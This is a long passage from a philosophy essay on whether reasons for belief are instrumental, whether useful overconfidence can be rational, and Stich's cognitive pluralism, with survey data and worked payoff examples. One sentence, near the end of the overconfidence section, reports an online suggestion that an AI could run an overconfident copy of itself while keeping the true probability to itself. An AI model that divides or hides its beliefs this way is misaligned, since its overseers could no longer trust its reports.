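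On this view, the strength of a reason to believe something depends on both how good the evidence is and how important it is to have a true belief. McGrath finds this implausible because it implies that a person with rather weak evidence on a very important question could have as strong a reason for belief as a person with excellent evidence on a trivial one. Intuitively, the person with excellent evidence has the stronger reason.

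### What non-philosophers think

Much of this debate relies on judgements about people like Nancy. In Müller and Díaz's two surveys, Americans read about Nancy, about a woman who walks past a sign saying which family donated a tree, or about a woman who overhears who has the 323rd entry in a Kansas phone directory. They answered true-or-false questions about the case. To accept the case as Kelly intended, they had to agree that the woman had reliable information, was not interested in the truth, did not prefer a true belief to a false one, and had no other goals that a true belief would serve.

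| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 189 | 301 |
| Rejected at least one of the four points | 109 | 174 |
| Said she preferred true beliefs to false ones | 69 | 106 |
| Said a true belief would serve her other goals | 24 | 61 |
| Included in the main analysis | 88 | 152 |
| Average agreement that she ought to believe it, from 1 to 7 | 5.50 | 5.63 |

The main analysis included people who thought a true belief would serve the woman's other goals, provided they accepted the other three points. Their inclusion does not explain the high agreement, since the averages were almost the same (5.44 and 5.64) among the 80 people in the first study and the 127 in the second who accepted all four points. Kelly's third premise therefore seems to match ordinary opinion, at least among people who can imagine someone as indifferent as he describes. More than half of the participants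 rejected some part of the description, which gives some support to Sharadin's view that people this indifferent are hard to recognise.

Müller and Díaz also asked which instrumentalist replies might explain these judgements. The more people agreed that the woman ought to believe the claim, the more they tended to agree that she *should* prefer to believe in line with the information, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.39. When the researchers considered all the proposed explanations together, only this one predicted the judgement. In the first study, the judgement did not correlate significantly with thinking that ignoring the information could lead to bad decisions or further false beliefs, which are explanations suggested by Kornblith and Schroeder. It did correlate with agreement with a statement about the value of trusting one another's testimony, but when the researchers asked directly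 about the values of the woman's social group in the second study, they found no significant correlation.

Müller and Díaz take this to favour views like Steglich-Petersen's. But an intrinsicalist also thinks the woman should prefer to follow her evidence, so agreeing with that statement does not make anyone an instrumentalist. They reply that participants agreed less with a statement of the intrinsicalist view. This was true in the first study, where agreement with the intrinsicalist statement averaged 4.39, compared with 4.99 for the other. But in the second study, participants agreed slightly more with the intrinsicalist statement, at 4.82 compared with 4.70. Neither study included anyone like Max, who would rather not know the truth.

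### Blame and basing

Instrumentalists also have to explain why people criticise one another's beliefs. Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that we are sometimes justified in blaming others for violating epistemic norms. If a person's reasons for belief come only from her own goals, it is often unclear why anyone else may expect her to follow them. Someone who leaves late and misses her train has frustrated her own plans, so strangers have no grounds for complaint. A theory based on the aims of a group may avoid this problem, because the other members have a stake in what each member believes.

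The objection requires a kind of blame that is about belief itself. If a shipowner talks himself into believing that a leaky ship is safe, we might blame him only for endangering the passengers. *Scepticism about epistemic blame* argues that there is probably no distinctively epistemic blame, because merely evaluating people's beliefs already does everything such blame is supposed to do. Piovarchy (2025) argues in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism* that such challenges fail. Ravi's friend doesn't have to take a side in this dispute, because he can call Ravi irrational without blaming him.

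McGrath also objects to how instrumentalists explain basing beliefs on reasons. Someone might see that it is pouring and conclude that the picnic will not go ahead. She has a good reason for this belief and holds it for that reason, which may be part of what makes it justified. According to instrumentalists, the rain gives her a reason only if she also has, or ought to have, the goal of knowing about the picnic. McGrath argues that they can't properly explain how she bases her belief on the rain.

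An instrumentalist could reply that goals make something a reason without being part of that reason. For example, a train's departure time is a woman's reason for hurrying to the station, although it would not be one if she didn't want to catch the train. The comparison is imperfect, because she would stop hurrying if she decided to stay at home, whereas someone who saw the rain would probably still conclude that the picnic was off even if they had no interest in it.

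### What this means for consistency and calibration

Even if Kelly is right, Kolodny can deny that anyone has reason to be consistent as such, and people who follow their evidence can be badly calibrated. The instrumentalist replies to Kelly may give Ravi reasons to be consistent and calibrated, but how far those reasons extend depends on which reply succeeds.

Kornblith's argument supports coherence where it affects decisions. Suppose Ravi sells books at an outdoor market and has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Renting a cover for his stall costs $55 a day, and without one, rain would ruin $100 worth of books. His credence in rain gives an expected loss of $60 without the cover, so he should rent it. But his credence in no rain implies a 40% chance of rain and an expected loss of $40, so he shouldn't. He can't make a sensible decision until he changes at least one of these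 credences. His beliefs about tax, however, may never cause him this kind of trouble, and the historian would be worse off if she gave up hundreds of true beliefs to be consistent.

Calibration matters to the bookseller too, but only up to a point. If it rains on just half of the days when Ravi says 70%, then on those days he spends $55 to avoid an average loss of $50. If he had said 52%, he would still have been slightly miscalibrated but would have made the right decision. Ada, who says 50% every day, would never rent the cover and would lose $50 a day on average. Ben would rent it on his 90% days and go without on his 10% days, when it rains a fifth of the time, so his average cost would be (55 + 20)/2 = $37.50. On Kornblith's argument, people therefore have more reason to want informative forecasts like Ben's than perfect calibration like Ada's.

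If Sharadin or Willoughby is right, most people have reason to be consistent and reasonably well calibrated about most things, but there can be exceptions, and Ravi's beliefs about tax could be one. To be confident of that, he would have to know that nothing he wants, now or later, depends on getting the answer right, and he probably doesn't know this about a subject that affects his income. Steglich-Petersen could add that Ravi ought to care about tax because he votes, so his indifference would be no excuse. Ravi would then have a reason to find out which of his beliefs is false, but this argument wouldn't give anyone a reason to resolve a contradiction about something trivial.

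Dyke's proposal may support calibration better than the others. A stranger can use a forecaster's "70%" without adjusting it only if the forecaster is calibrated, so a community that shares forecasts has good reason to demand calibration from everyone who makes them. People who rely on one another's word have a similar reason to object to contradictions. But groups also have other aims. A political party might hold together better if its members believed all of its promises, including ones that can't all be kept. A theory that bases reasons for belief on the aims of groups needs an explanation of why those members would not have a reason to be inconsistent.

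## Whether useful overconfidence can be rational

Individuals, like political parties, can gain from false beliefs. Suppose Omar has an illness that 60% of patients like him survive. If he were 90% sure of surviving, he would sleep better and find the treatment easier to bear. Or suppose Tess is starting a manufacturing company. *Overconfidence*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, cites a study in which over 60% of new US manufacturers left the market within five years. Unless Tess knows she has a special advantage, she should give her company less than a 40% chance of lasting that long, but she would work harder and raise money more easily if she were 80% sure it would.

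Both would really be overconfident, unlike people who only look overconfident because a test was hard. But they needn't be incoherent. Omar could have a credence of 0.9 that he will survive and 0.1 that he won't. These credences satisfy the probability axioms but don't fit his evidence. So if something is wrong with his confidence, we can't use the arguments for coherence to explain what it is.

### A contest over a contract

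In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) ask how overconfidence could survive natural selection when it leads to so many mistakes. In their model, two rivals can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one takes the prize. Each claims the prize only if she thinks she is stronger, but her estimate of her rival's strength is off by a fixed amount and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

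Suppose the prize is a contract worth $10,000 to either Tess or a rival firm, and a price war would cost each of them $4,000. Tess's real strength is 10. Each side misjudges the other's strength by 2, either too high or too low, and is overconfident, overestimating its own strength by 2. Tess thinks her strength is 12 and the rival's is 11, so she bids. The rival's real strength must be 9 or 13, and the rival sees Tess's as 8 or 12, which gives four cases.

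| Rival's real strength | Tess's strength as the rival sees it | Result | Tess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | The rival stays out | $10,000 |
| 9 | 8 | Both bid, and Tess wins | $6,000 |
| 13 | 12 | Both bid, and Tess loses | −$4,000 |
| 13 | 8 | Both bid, and Tess loses | −$4,000 |

If the four cases are equally likely, Tess gains $2,000 on average. If she had known her strength was 10, she would have thought the rival stronger, stayed out and gained nothing. But if the contract were worth only $4,000, her overconfidence would lose her $1,000 on average. She breaks even when the prize is one and a half times the cost of the fight.

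Johnson and Fowler find the same threshold for whole populations. Above it, the only stable population is one in which everyone overestimates themselves by exactly the size of the error they make about others. In a version where the errors vary in size along a bell curve, the threshold falls to about 0.7, so overconfidence can be an advantage even when a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. Below that threshold underconfidence does best, and unbiased people do best only exactly at it.

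However, Tess didn't need a false belief to make her $2,000. If she had known her own strength and how large the errors were, she could have worked out the four payoffs and bid anyway. Unbiased people do badly in this model because they bid only when they think they are stronger, however valuable the contract is. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their overconfident agents act *as if* they had calculated the expected payoffs, and suggest that natural selection may have favoured overconfidence because it led to the same choices faster or with less effort.

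Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, distinguish cognitive biases from outcome biases and argue that only cognitive biases can be optimal. They think explanations based on winning conflicts still lack crucial parts, and that a better theory may have to explain how the mechanisms behind behaviour came to be limited. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, suggest some limits. A brain may be unable to track all the relevant probabilities and losses, and evolution can only build on what already exists. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson doubts that explanations based on the losses from errors fit the data on unrealistic optimism.

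Johnson and colleagues compare such biases to a smoke alarm, which goes off when someone burns toast because missing a real fire would be far worse. But a man can leave the house whenever the alarm sounds while thinking it is probably toast. Similarly, Tess has time to calculate before she bids, so whatever limits shaped her ancestors' brains give her no reason to believe she is stronger than she is.

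Her belief would matter more if other people could see it. Johnson and Fowler's model leaves this out, since nobody in it knows how confident anyone else is. In real life, a rival might stay out if it was obvious that Tess would bid whatever happened, and investors can't easily tell well-founded confidence from overconfidence. The biologist Robert Trivers has proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. If Tess is a poor actor, she may need the belief to get these benefits.

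### Happier but not healthier

Omar wants peace of mind, which also depends on what he believes. In 1988, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most people overestimate their own qualities, their control over events and their future prospects. In their view, these "positive illusions" help people stay happy, pursue their goals and cope with stress. The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later reviewed which false beliefs might be adaptations and tentatively accepted only positive illusions. In *Evolving beliefs*, they report that some commentators thought they had accepted too much and others too little.

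Critics such as Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied that illusions do harm in the long run, because people who boast lose friends and people who think they are already good don't try to improve. The evidence from questionnaires was also a problem, because someone who exaggerates his abilities may exaggerate his happiness too. Illusions and happiness would then be correlated in the answers even if illusions made nobody happier.

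Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) tested these claims in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* by combining 299 samples with about 127,000 people in total. They studied self-enhancement, the tendency to have an unrealistically positive view of oneself. Zell, Stockus and colleagues (2022) did the same for physical health in *Self‐enhancement and physical health*, combining 87 studies with about 22,000 people in total.

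| Outcome | Meta-analysis | Studies | Correlation with self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported well-being | Dufner and colleagues | 237 | 0.18 |
| Self-reported well-being in adversity | Dufner and colleagues | 19 | 0.16 |
| Well-being as judged by others | Dufner and colleagues | 29 | 0.12 |
| Physical health, all measures | Zell and colleagues | 87 | 0.01 |
| Physical health of people with an illness or obesity | Zell and colleagues | 17 | 0.02 |
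| Self-rated physical health | Zell and colleagues | 9 | 0.09 |
| Biomarkers, such as blood pressure | Zell and colleagues | 17 | −0.13 |

Self-enhancement is linked to well-being even when other people judge how well someone is doing, so the link is not just an effect of people exaggerating their own happiness. In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement predicted later well-being even after researchers controlled for initial well-being. But the link is weak. A correlation of 0.18 means that self-enhancement accounts for about 3% of the variation in well-being between people.

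It is also unclear whether the error itself helps. Most of the studies measured self-enhancement with questionnaires about narcissism or the tendency to give flattering answers, which may pick up other traits. In 25 better studies, researchers compared people's self-ratings with test scores or with other people's ratings, and the correlation was 0.20. This suggests that, of two equally able people, the one with the higher opinion of herself tends to be happier. But an abler person whose equally high opinion of herself was accurate might be just as happy.

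Omar might therefore feel better if he became overconfident, but there is little reason to expect him to be healthier. The studies of biomarkers even provide slight evidence that he would be less healthy. The evidence on health is limited, though, because nearly half of the studies used the same questionnaire, which may mostly measure the wish to impress others. In six studies that asked people to compare themselves with others, the correlation between overconfidence and health was 0.18.

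Dufner and colleagues found that strangers tended to think well of self-enhancers, but people who had known them for a long time did not. Those who exaggerated their competence seemed more capable to others but also less warm. Overconfidence might therefore help Tess more at a first meeting with investors than in years of working with a business partner. However, these findings are correlations between personality and reputation, so they don't show that becoming more confident would help her persuade anyone.

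Some psychologists have also claimed that depressed people see themselves more accurately than others do, which would suggest that mental health depends on illusions. *Depressive realism*, a meta-analysis, found a positive bias of 0.14 standard deviations in depressed people and 0.29 in others. The difference nearly disappeared in studies that could check answers against an objective standard. Another meta-analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (2026), attributes the mixed findings partly to differences between tasks. Still, *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency* argues that irrational beliefs sometimes support people at a critical time, and that some mental health problems emerge when people give up such beliefs.

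### What a benefit can justify

Even if confidence would help Omar, many philosophers would say that this gives him no reason to believe he will survive. Reisner (2021), in *The pragmatic foundations of non-derivative pluralism about reasons for belief*, calls this view alethicism. It holds that only considerations related to truth bear on what a person ought to believe. Omar's sleep is then the wrong kind of reason for the belief, although it is a good reason to want the belief and to try to acquire it. On this view, if a hypnotist could make him 90% sure he will survive, it would be rational for him to see the hypnotist, even though the resulting belief would be irrational.

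This fits Kelly's objection to instrumentalism, since Omar's sleep has no more bearing on whether he will survive than Max's evening plans had on how the series ended. But Omar may want to know what he should believe when he takes everything into account, including his sleep. An alethicist has to tell him either that this is the same question as what his evidence supports or that it has no answer.

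Pragmatists think that all reasons for belief are practical. They can accept Kornblith's argument that true beliefs usually help people get what they want, and add that Omar should be overconfident when true beliefs don't help. Reisner objects that this makes evidence matter in the wrong way. Suppose that pleasure were the only benefit that counted. Most beliefs about distant stars affect people's pleasure only because it is satisfying to think one's beliefs are well supported. A baseless belief about a star would then be as good as a well-supported one if the person thought it was well supported.

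Reisner's own view, which he calls welfarist pluralism, treats both kinds of reason as real. It goes roughly as follows:

1. What a person ought to believe ultimately depends on well-being, whether her own or other people's.
2. Being in a good epistemic state, such as believing what the evidence supports, is a basic part of well-being. It is good for her even if it brings no pleasure or success.
3. So evidence gives her reasons for belief, and so do comfort and achievement, and neither kind of reason derives from the other.
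4. Both contribute to the same total, so we can weigh them against each other.

On this view, Omar loses something by being overconfident even if he never finds out, much as a person whose happy experiences were all produced by a machine would be missing something. But months of good sleep might outweigh that loss. He could then be right, all things considered, to believe that he will probably survive, even though he is more confident than his evidence supports.

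The argument depends heavily on step 2. Knowing the official beverage of Delaware seems unlikely to make Nancy's life go better. If it doesn't, Reisner can't explain why her friend's testimony gives her a reason to believe that it is milk. If it makes her life go better by a tiny amount, a small bribe could outweigh excellent evidence. Reisner could accept this and say that a bribed Nancy would believe what she ought to, but would not be responding well to her evidence. This reply is less absurd than it sounds, but it gives up the idea that strong evidence settles what to believe.

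Reisner doubts that consistency is a basic part of well-being, because it relates a person's mental states to each other and not to the world. He thinks people have reason to be consistent because contradictory beliefs can't both be true, and because consistency is usually useful. But inconsistency can be useful too, for instance when it makes a person hard for an opponent to predict. If Reisner is right, Ravi has a reason to resolve the conflict in his beliefs about tax even if he doesn't care about it, but something else could outweigh that reason.

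Omar's visit to the hypnotist could be rational on all three views. The views differ on how to assess his belief afterwards, and so on whether he has any reason to keep it when a friend reminds him of the survival rate.

### Getting the belief and living with it

Omar may not be able to become overconfident without a hypnotist. In *If epistemic and instrumental rationality strongly conflict*, an online discussion, one person imagines an all-powerful being that will destroy everything you value unless you stop believing that red pandas exist. Another replies that he knows of no way to do this, partly because he would know what he was trying to do. A third thinks she might have a 5% chance of succeeding, and practises by telling herself that red pandas look too cute to be real and that the videos might show puppets.

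Overconfidence is probably easier to acquire, because evidence about oneself is often vague and people can choose what to dwell on. One participant overcame his fear of approaching groups of strangers by thinking "they'll like you", although about one group in four rebuffed him. Someone replied that he clearly still knew the real odds, so he had probably stopped thinking about rejection. If so, he got the benefit without the false belief. Omar could try the same thing by keeping his credence at 0.6 and thinking about what he will do when he recovers.

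In one example from the discussion, a person's chance of success is always three quarters of her credence that she will succeed. If she is certain of success, she has a 75% chance of succeeding. The only accurate credence is 0, since any other is higher than the chance it produces. If she cared only about accuracy, she would do best to be certain of failing, and she would then fail. In this case, following the accuracy argument would be a terrible choice for anyone who wants to succeed.

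But Tess needs accurate beliefs to know when overconfidence will help her. Hers gained her $2,000 when the contract was worth $10,000 and lost her $1,000 when it was worth $4,000, so she has to know roughly what the contract is worth before she decides how confident to be. She also has to know how bold her competitors are. The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo designed an experimental market in which the best-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10. If five entrants lost, the gains and losses cancelled out, and if more than five lost, the entrants lost money as a group. Once Tess has talked herself into being sure of her company, she will also find it hard to notice that circumstances have changed.

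A useful false belief can also affect decisions other than the ones it helps with. Suppose the woman who is certain of success, but really has a 75% chance, can take a bet that pays her $100 if she succeeds and costs her $10,000 if she fails. She thinks she is sure to gain $100, but her expected loss is 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.75 × $100 = $2,425. Tess is in similar danger if someone suggests that she put her house up as security for a loan.

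The discussion suggests that an AI could avoid this by running a copy of itself that believed success was certain, keeping the true figure of 75% to itself, and taking back control if anything unexpected happened. People seem to do something similar, though less reliably, when they stop a comforting belief from influencing their other decisions and distrust offers that look too good. The woman might work as if success were certain and still refuse the bet. But if she really has a credence of 1 while she works and 0.75 when money is at stake, she is protecting herself from her overconfidence by being incoherent.

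## Pluralist objections to a single standard of good reasoning

A woman who works as if success were certain but bets as if it were not is incoherent, yet she seems to manage well. Perhaps her way of thinking is just as good as the coherent one. Stephen Stich defended this kind of view in a 1990 book, where he also argued that most people, on reflection, have no special reason to want their beliefs to be true.

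### Pluralism and relativism

In the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive pluralism*, Stich separates a claim about how people reason from one about how they should. Descriptive cognitive pluralism is the view that different people or cultures form and revise their beliefs in significantly different ways. Normative cognitive pluralism is the view that there is no single way people ought to reason, because various very different ways may all be equally good.

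Relativism is a kind of normative pluralism on which different ways of reasoning are good for different people. Suppose two roads lead from a village to the sea. Pluralism without relativism is like both roads being equally quick for everyone, whereas relativism is like the quicker road depending on where in the village a person lives.

Descriptive pluralism doesn't establish either view. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, describes experiments in which Richard Nisbett and his colleagues compared Westerners with East Asians. The Westerners relied more on rules and categories and tried to avoid contradiction, while the East Asians paid more attention to context and sought a middle way between opposing claims. If Ravi and his friend had learned to reason in such different ways, one of them might still be reasoning better. Many social scientists who reported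 unfamiliar patterns of thought in other societies judged them inferior, calling them "primitive" or "pre-logical".

Stich compares reasoning with language. Most people think one language is as good as another, and that you should use the one people around you understand. Few would say the same about reasoning, so we need to know what makes one way of reasoning better than another.

### The Genie's offers

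Stich (1991), summarizing two chapters of his book *The Fragmentation of Reason*, imagines a powerful genie who offers to change how our minds form beliefs. The genie could give us more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones, or more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich thinks most of us will find neither change especially tempting once we see clearly what the genie is offering.

Stich begins with justification. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's analysis, a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that would produce mostly true beliefs in "normal" worlds, meaning those where our general beliefs about the world are true. Judging the process by its reliability in the actual world, or in some other set of worlds, would give us a different concept. Stich thinks the only special thing about our concept is that we happen to have it, through historical accident. So, in his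 view, learning that a way of reasoning counts as "justified" should matter no more to us than learning that it meets the standard expressed by a word in Yoruba.

His argument about truth has the same structure but is more surprising. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A belief is a state of the brain. It is true or false only because some mapping pairs it with a condition that the world may or may not meet.
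2. Many mappings are possible, and each defines its own counterpart of truth.
3. We use one particular mapping because of historical and cultural accident, and it is not especially simple or natural.
4. Once people see this, few of them will value true beliefs for their own sake.
5. True beliefs could still be the most useful ones to have, but nobody has shown this, and some counterpart of truth is bound to be more useful.
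6. So most people have no good reason to judge ways of reasoning by how much truth they produce.

Stich illustrates the second step with the belief that the ancient philosopher Thales drank water. Philosophers sometimes imagine a liquid, XYZ, that seems like water but has a different chemical composition. Our mapping links the word "water" to H2O through the word's causal history, so the belief is true only if Thales drank H2O. Another mapping would link "water" to both H2O and XYZ, and the belief would count as correct if Thales drank either. Stich marks such counterparts of truth with asterisks, so we can call a belief that is correct on this other mapping "starred-true".

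In reply to his critics, Stich adds that valuing truth is conservative. Our mapping from mental states to truth conditions applies only to minds fairly similar to ours. A very different mind might have states that helped it get whatever it wanted, but if our mapping doesn't apply to those states, they are neither true nor false. Someone who wanted true beliefs would have to refuse such a mind, however useful it was.

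### Harry's flight

Stich uses the example of a traveller called Harry to show that true beliefs are not always useful. Harry correctly believes that his plane leaves at 7:45, so he catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had falsely believed that it left at 8:15, he would have missed it and lived.

Stich concludes that all cognitive value is pragmatic. On his view, a way of reasoning is good for a person if it is likely to bring about what she values for its own sake, such as health, happiness or the welfare of her children. This makes him a relativist, because the best way of reasoning may differ between people who value different things or live in different circumstances.

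Stich also thinks that before we say someone reasons badly, we should make sure there is a better alternative they could actually use. A subject who breaks the rules of probability in an experiment may therefore be reasoning as well as we can ask. If we apply this standard to Ravi, we should ask whether he could adopt another way of thinking that would bring him more of what he values, rather than whether his two beliefs about tax conflict.

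Harry's case is weaker than it looks. Loewer (1993) compares a true belief to a good bet in *The Value of Truth*. If you win $1,000 on any card but an ace and lose $1,000 on an ace, you should take the bet, and you were not foolish to take it even if an ace comes up. In Loewer's version, Harry thinks his plane is equally likely to leave at eight or nine, and there is a 2% chance that the eight o'clock plane will crash. The table shows the average value of each choice for Harry, with dying in the crash counted as 0.

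| | His plane leaves at eight | His plane leaves at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out at seven | 9.8 | 10 |
| Sets out at eight | 8 | 11 |

If Harry doesn't check the departure time, he should set out at seven, for an average of 9.9. If he finds out the right time, he can set out at seven for the early plane and at eight for the late one, for an average of (9.8 + 11)/2 = 10.4. If his way of forming beliefs always gave him the wrong time, he would do the reverse, for an average of (8 + 10)/2 = 9. So before he knows how the day will turn out, he has good reason to prefer the truth, even though acting on it leads to his death in Stich's story.

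Harry would do even better if he always held whichever belief led to the best result. But he can aim for this only by finding out whether the plane will crash, which would mean seeking another truth.

Loewer's calculation applies to beliefs that bear on a decision, so, like Kornblith's argument about toasters, it may not cover Ravi's beliefs about tax. It also assumes that Harry has coherent credences and chooses whatever has the highest expected value, so it is an argument that coherent people should want the truth and can't be used to persuade Ravi to be coherent. Loewer also admits that we could live in a world where the truth usually harms us. His evidence that we don't is everyday experience, such as people catching more trains when they check accurate timetables.

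### Caring about the world

Miščević (1991), in *Caring About the Truth*, attacks the fourth step of Stich's argument. He argues that a man who cares whether his belief that Mary loves him is true is interested in Mary, not in how his brain states map onto the world. People care about being healthy, though few would be moved by a technical chart of what each of their organs should be doing. In the same way, they can care about truth even though it may seem a strange thing to value when described as a relation between brain states and conditions. Loewer similarly points out that money is valuable even though what counts as money depends on people's attitudes.

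Miščević also doubts that people who use different mappings have different goals. A biologist who speaks only English wants her English sentences to be true, and a Croatian colleague wants the same for his Croatian ones, but both want to get the facts right. Suppose two scholars are studying the biblical story of Jonah. One uses "Jonah" for whoever originally had the name, even if he had none of the adventures in the story. The other uses it for whoever had those adventures, even if he had some other name. "Jonah was a Moabite" could be true on one mapping and false on the other, but we would hardly say that only one of these scholars was interested in the truth.

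Miščević thinks people would behave very oddly if they were impartial between mappings. For example, a physicist might find that her equations are false but would be mostly correct if they were about nineteenth-century German opera. If she were impartial, she should be delighted to reinterpret them. A normal physicist would not care, because she wanted to know about physics and chose that subject before she looked for the answer.

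Stich could reply that the choice of mapping sometimes matters to people. A thirsty traveller who believes there is water in a well doesn't mind whether it is H2O or XYZ, so a starred-true belief would suit her as well as a true one. But if she asked whether the well contains something she can drink, she would want a true answer. The example shows that people care more about some truths than others, which is compatible with caring about truth.

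### The symposium on Stich's book

In 1991 a philosophy journal published four critics' comments on the book, along with Stich's reply, *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*. Gilbert Harman suggested that the argument doesn't work against an "immanent" notion of truth, which applies only to sentences in a person's own language of thought. Stich answered that anyone who valued truth in this sense would be a "reactionary". In his example, a schoolboy who has never heard of valence can't yet think that hydrogen has a valence of +1, so he would have no reason to accept the Genie's offer of new scientific concepts. This reply works only if the boy values nothing but the truth of thoughts he can already have. If he is curious about hydrogen, he has a reason to learn how chemists think about it.

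Harman and Goldman both raised a more serious problem, that if Stich's argument worked, a similar one would show that we needn't care whether our desires come true. Stich said he had never managed to fill in the details of this second argument. One way is to note that a desire to drink water is presumably a brain state too, and needs a mapping to determine what would satisfy it. If we use that mapping only because of a historical accident, it seems we should care no more about satisfying our desires than about satisfying them in some starred sense. Stich can't easily accept this, since he judges reasoning by whether it brings about what people value.

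He answered that the Genie offers to change our minds, not the world. For desires, this would mean changing what we want so that the world as it is satisfies more of our wants. Most people would refuse, because accepting would be like becoming a Stoic. That is probably true, but it doesn't address what determines whether a desire is satisfied. If the accidental history of our mapping doesn't stop satisfied desires from mattering, it is unclear why it should stop true beliefs from mattering.

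William Lycan agreed with Stich that there is nothing very special about truth, but compared it to driving on the right. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on as long as they all use the same one, but switching would be expensive. Lycan argued that people should keep the notion of truth because they already use it to communicate. Stich answered that there are only two sides of the road but many possible counterparts of truth, so we might gradually improve on ours through small changes. Lycan also thought that natural selection could hardly have done much better than to give us methods that lead to truth. Stich doubted this, but conceded that neither of them had much evidence.

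Goldman suggested that if other cultures evaluate beliefs differently, we could add their concepts to our own. Stich replied that being able to apply a concept doesn't make anyone care about it. He could learn to rank beliefs by how well they fit a sacred text, but he would not value the highest-ranked beliefs. Ravi could similarly say that he sees his beliefs conflict but doesn't value consistency.

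L. Jonathan Cohen objected that people may value different possible worlds, but there is only one actual world to know about. Stich suspected that Cohen was right about something important and admitted that he didn't know what to say about it. However, there may be several equally good ways of learning about one world, just as surveyors can accurately map the same valley by different methods. Cohen's objection is stronger against pluralists who think that methods can be equally good even when their results contradict each other.

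### Whether Stich can do without truth

To judge ways of reasoning by their results, we have to find out what the results are. When the Genie describes his offers, we rely on his description, and if it is wrong we might choose a change that ruins our lives. Stich could reply that for this purpose we need only beliefs with some useful counterpart of truth. But we would then have to find out which counterpart is useful, and it is hard to see how we could do that without wanting the truth about it.

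Miščević presents a similar problem as a dilemma. If people shouldn't care about truth, Stich has no reason to be pleased that his view is true, and if they should, his view is false. Stich might answer that his view, if true, has liberating consequences, but Miščević replies that at least one truth would then be worth caring about. This reply is weaker than it seems, because Stich can accept that some truths are useful while denying that truths are valuable for their own sake and that usefulness always favours them over the alternatives.

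Solomon (1994), reviewing Stich's *The Fragmentation of Reason*, points out that Stich could give up his attack on truth and keep the rest of his position. Even if there are several acceptable concepts of truth, it follows only that there is no unique set of true sentences, not that truth is worthless. We can judge ways of reasoning by how well they serve health and happiness whether or not truth is also a worthwhile goal.

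The most defensible version of pluralism seems to be that people who agree on the facts can reason differently, each in a way that serves what they value. Omar wants peace of mind during his treatment, while a researcher studying his illness wants to know who survives it. They could agree on the survival rate and that it matters whether the figure is true. But it might suit Omar to check it once and then think about other things, and suit the researcher to look for every flaw in it.

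Solomon doubts that people are any better at reaching goals like happiness than at reaching the truth, since some experiments suggest that they misjudge what they will enjoy. She also notes that Stich allows scientists the goal of discovering important truths about nature, which she finds inconsistent with the rest of the book. Stich could reply that scientists are among the few who value truth for its own sake. But then they, too, should lose interest in truth once they learn how accidental our mapping is, and there is no sign that they do.

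Labinaz complains that Stich never describes his alternatives to truth in enough detail for anyone to pursue them. A false belief saves Harry only by accident, and nobody has identified a kind of untrue belief that would regularly help people. Stich's own rule strengthens this objection. He holds that we shouldn't criticise a way of reasoning until we have found a better one that people can use. By that rule, we can't criticise the pursuit of truth just because something better might exist.

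Stich does not think that anything goes, though some critics have accused him of it, since a person can easily reason in ways that frustrate her own goals. As Michael Bishop has pointed out, Stich judges every way of reasoning by whether it is likely to bring about what the person values. He is a pluralist about methods but has a single standard for judging them. By that standard, Ravi's friend can object to Ravi's tolerating contradictions only if doing so will get in the way of something Ravi wants.

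### Rationality as winning

Members of the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong, also often judge reasoning by its results, but few share Stich's doubts about truth. Yudkowsky's *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* counts both having accurate beliefs and achieving one's values as aims of rationality.

The community's best-known slogan comes from Yudkowsky (2009), in *Rationality is Systematized Winning*. He had in mind Newcomb's problem, in which a being called Omega offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and Omega has already put $1 million in it if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both. Omega's predictions have been right 99 times out of 100.

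Many philosophers think you should take both boxes. Omega has already made its decision, so whatever is in the opaque box, taking both gets you $1,000 more. But if Omega is 99% reliable, people who take only the opaque box win $990,000 on average, and people who take both win $11,000. Defenders of taking both can say that Omega rewards unreasonable people. Yudkowsky rejected this defense, arguing that if people you call irrational predictably do better than you, you should reconsider what you mean by "rational".

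LessWrong's wiki page *Rationality is systematized winning* states that it is not rational to cling to a method that systematically gives worse results than another, even one you have long cherished as rational. The slogan in its title judges any rule of thought by how well it serves an agent's goals, and this would include rules requiring consistency and calibration. Suppose a trader kept her credences coherent but lost money year after year to rivals whose credences were incoherent. According to the slogan, she should find out what they were doing right rather than take pride in her coherence.

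Several readers objected that rational people maximise what they can *expect* to win, and that what they actually win also depends on luck. Harry, for example, would have "won" by getting the time wrong. The word "systematized" is meant to exclude such cases. Yudkowsky later explained that he had intended winning as a check on how rational someone can claim to be. Repeated losses are evidence against a person's method, but a single loss proves little.

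Another reader imagined an Omega that fills the opaque box only for irrational people. If rationality is whatever wins, the choices that win the million would be rational, and Omega would leave the box empty. Such an Omega may be impossible to build, but the example suggests that we need some idea of rationality that doesn't depend on the prize.

A later LessWrong essay, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, defends a narrower definition of rationality as the study of ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions. People often win by copying their neighbours and working hard, and they may never benefit enough from becoming good at sifting evidence to justify the years it takes. The essay also warns that success in life is a slow and noisy signal, so it is hard to tell from it which habits of thought are working. This is a particular problem for people who hope to win by believing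 falsehoods. The first members of a group to try this may be careful reasoners who can tell when it is safe, but those who join later, attracted by the promise of winning, may reason too badly to notice that they are losing.

### What winning leaves open

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that the slogan gives very little guidance about what to believe. They consider four possible meanings of "winning".

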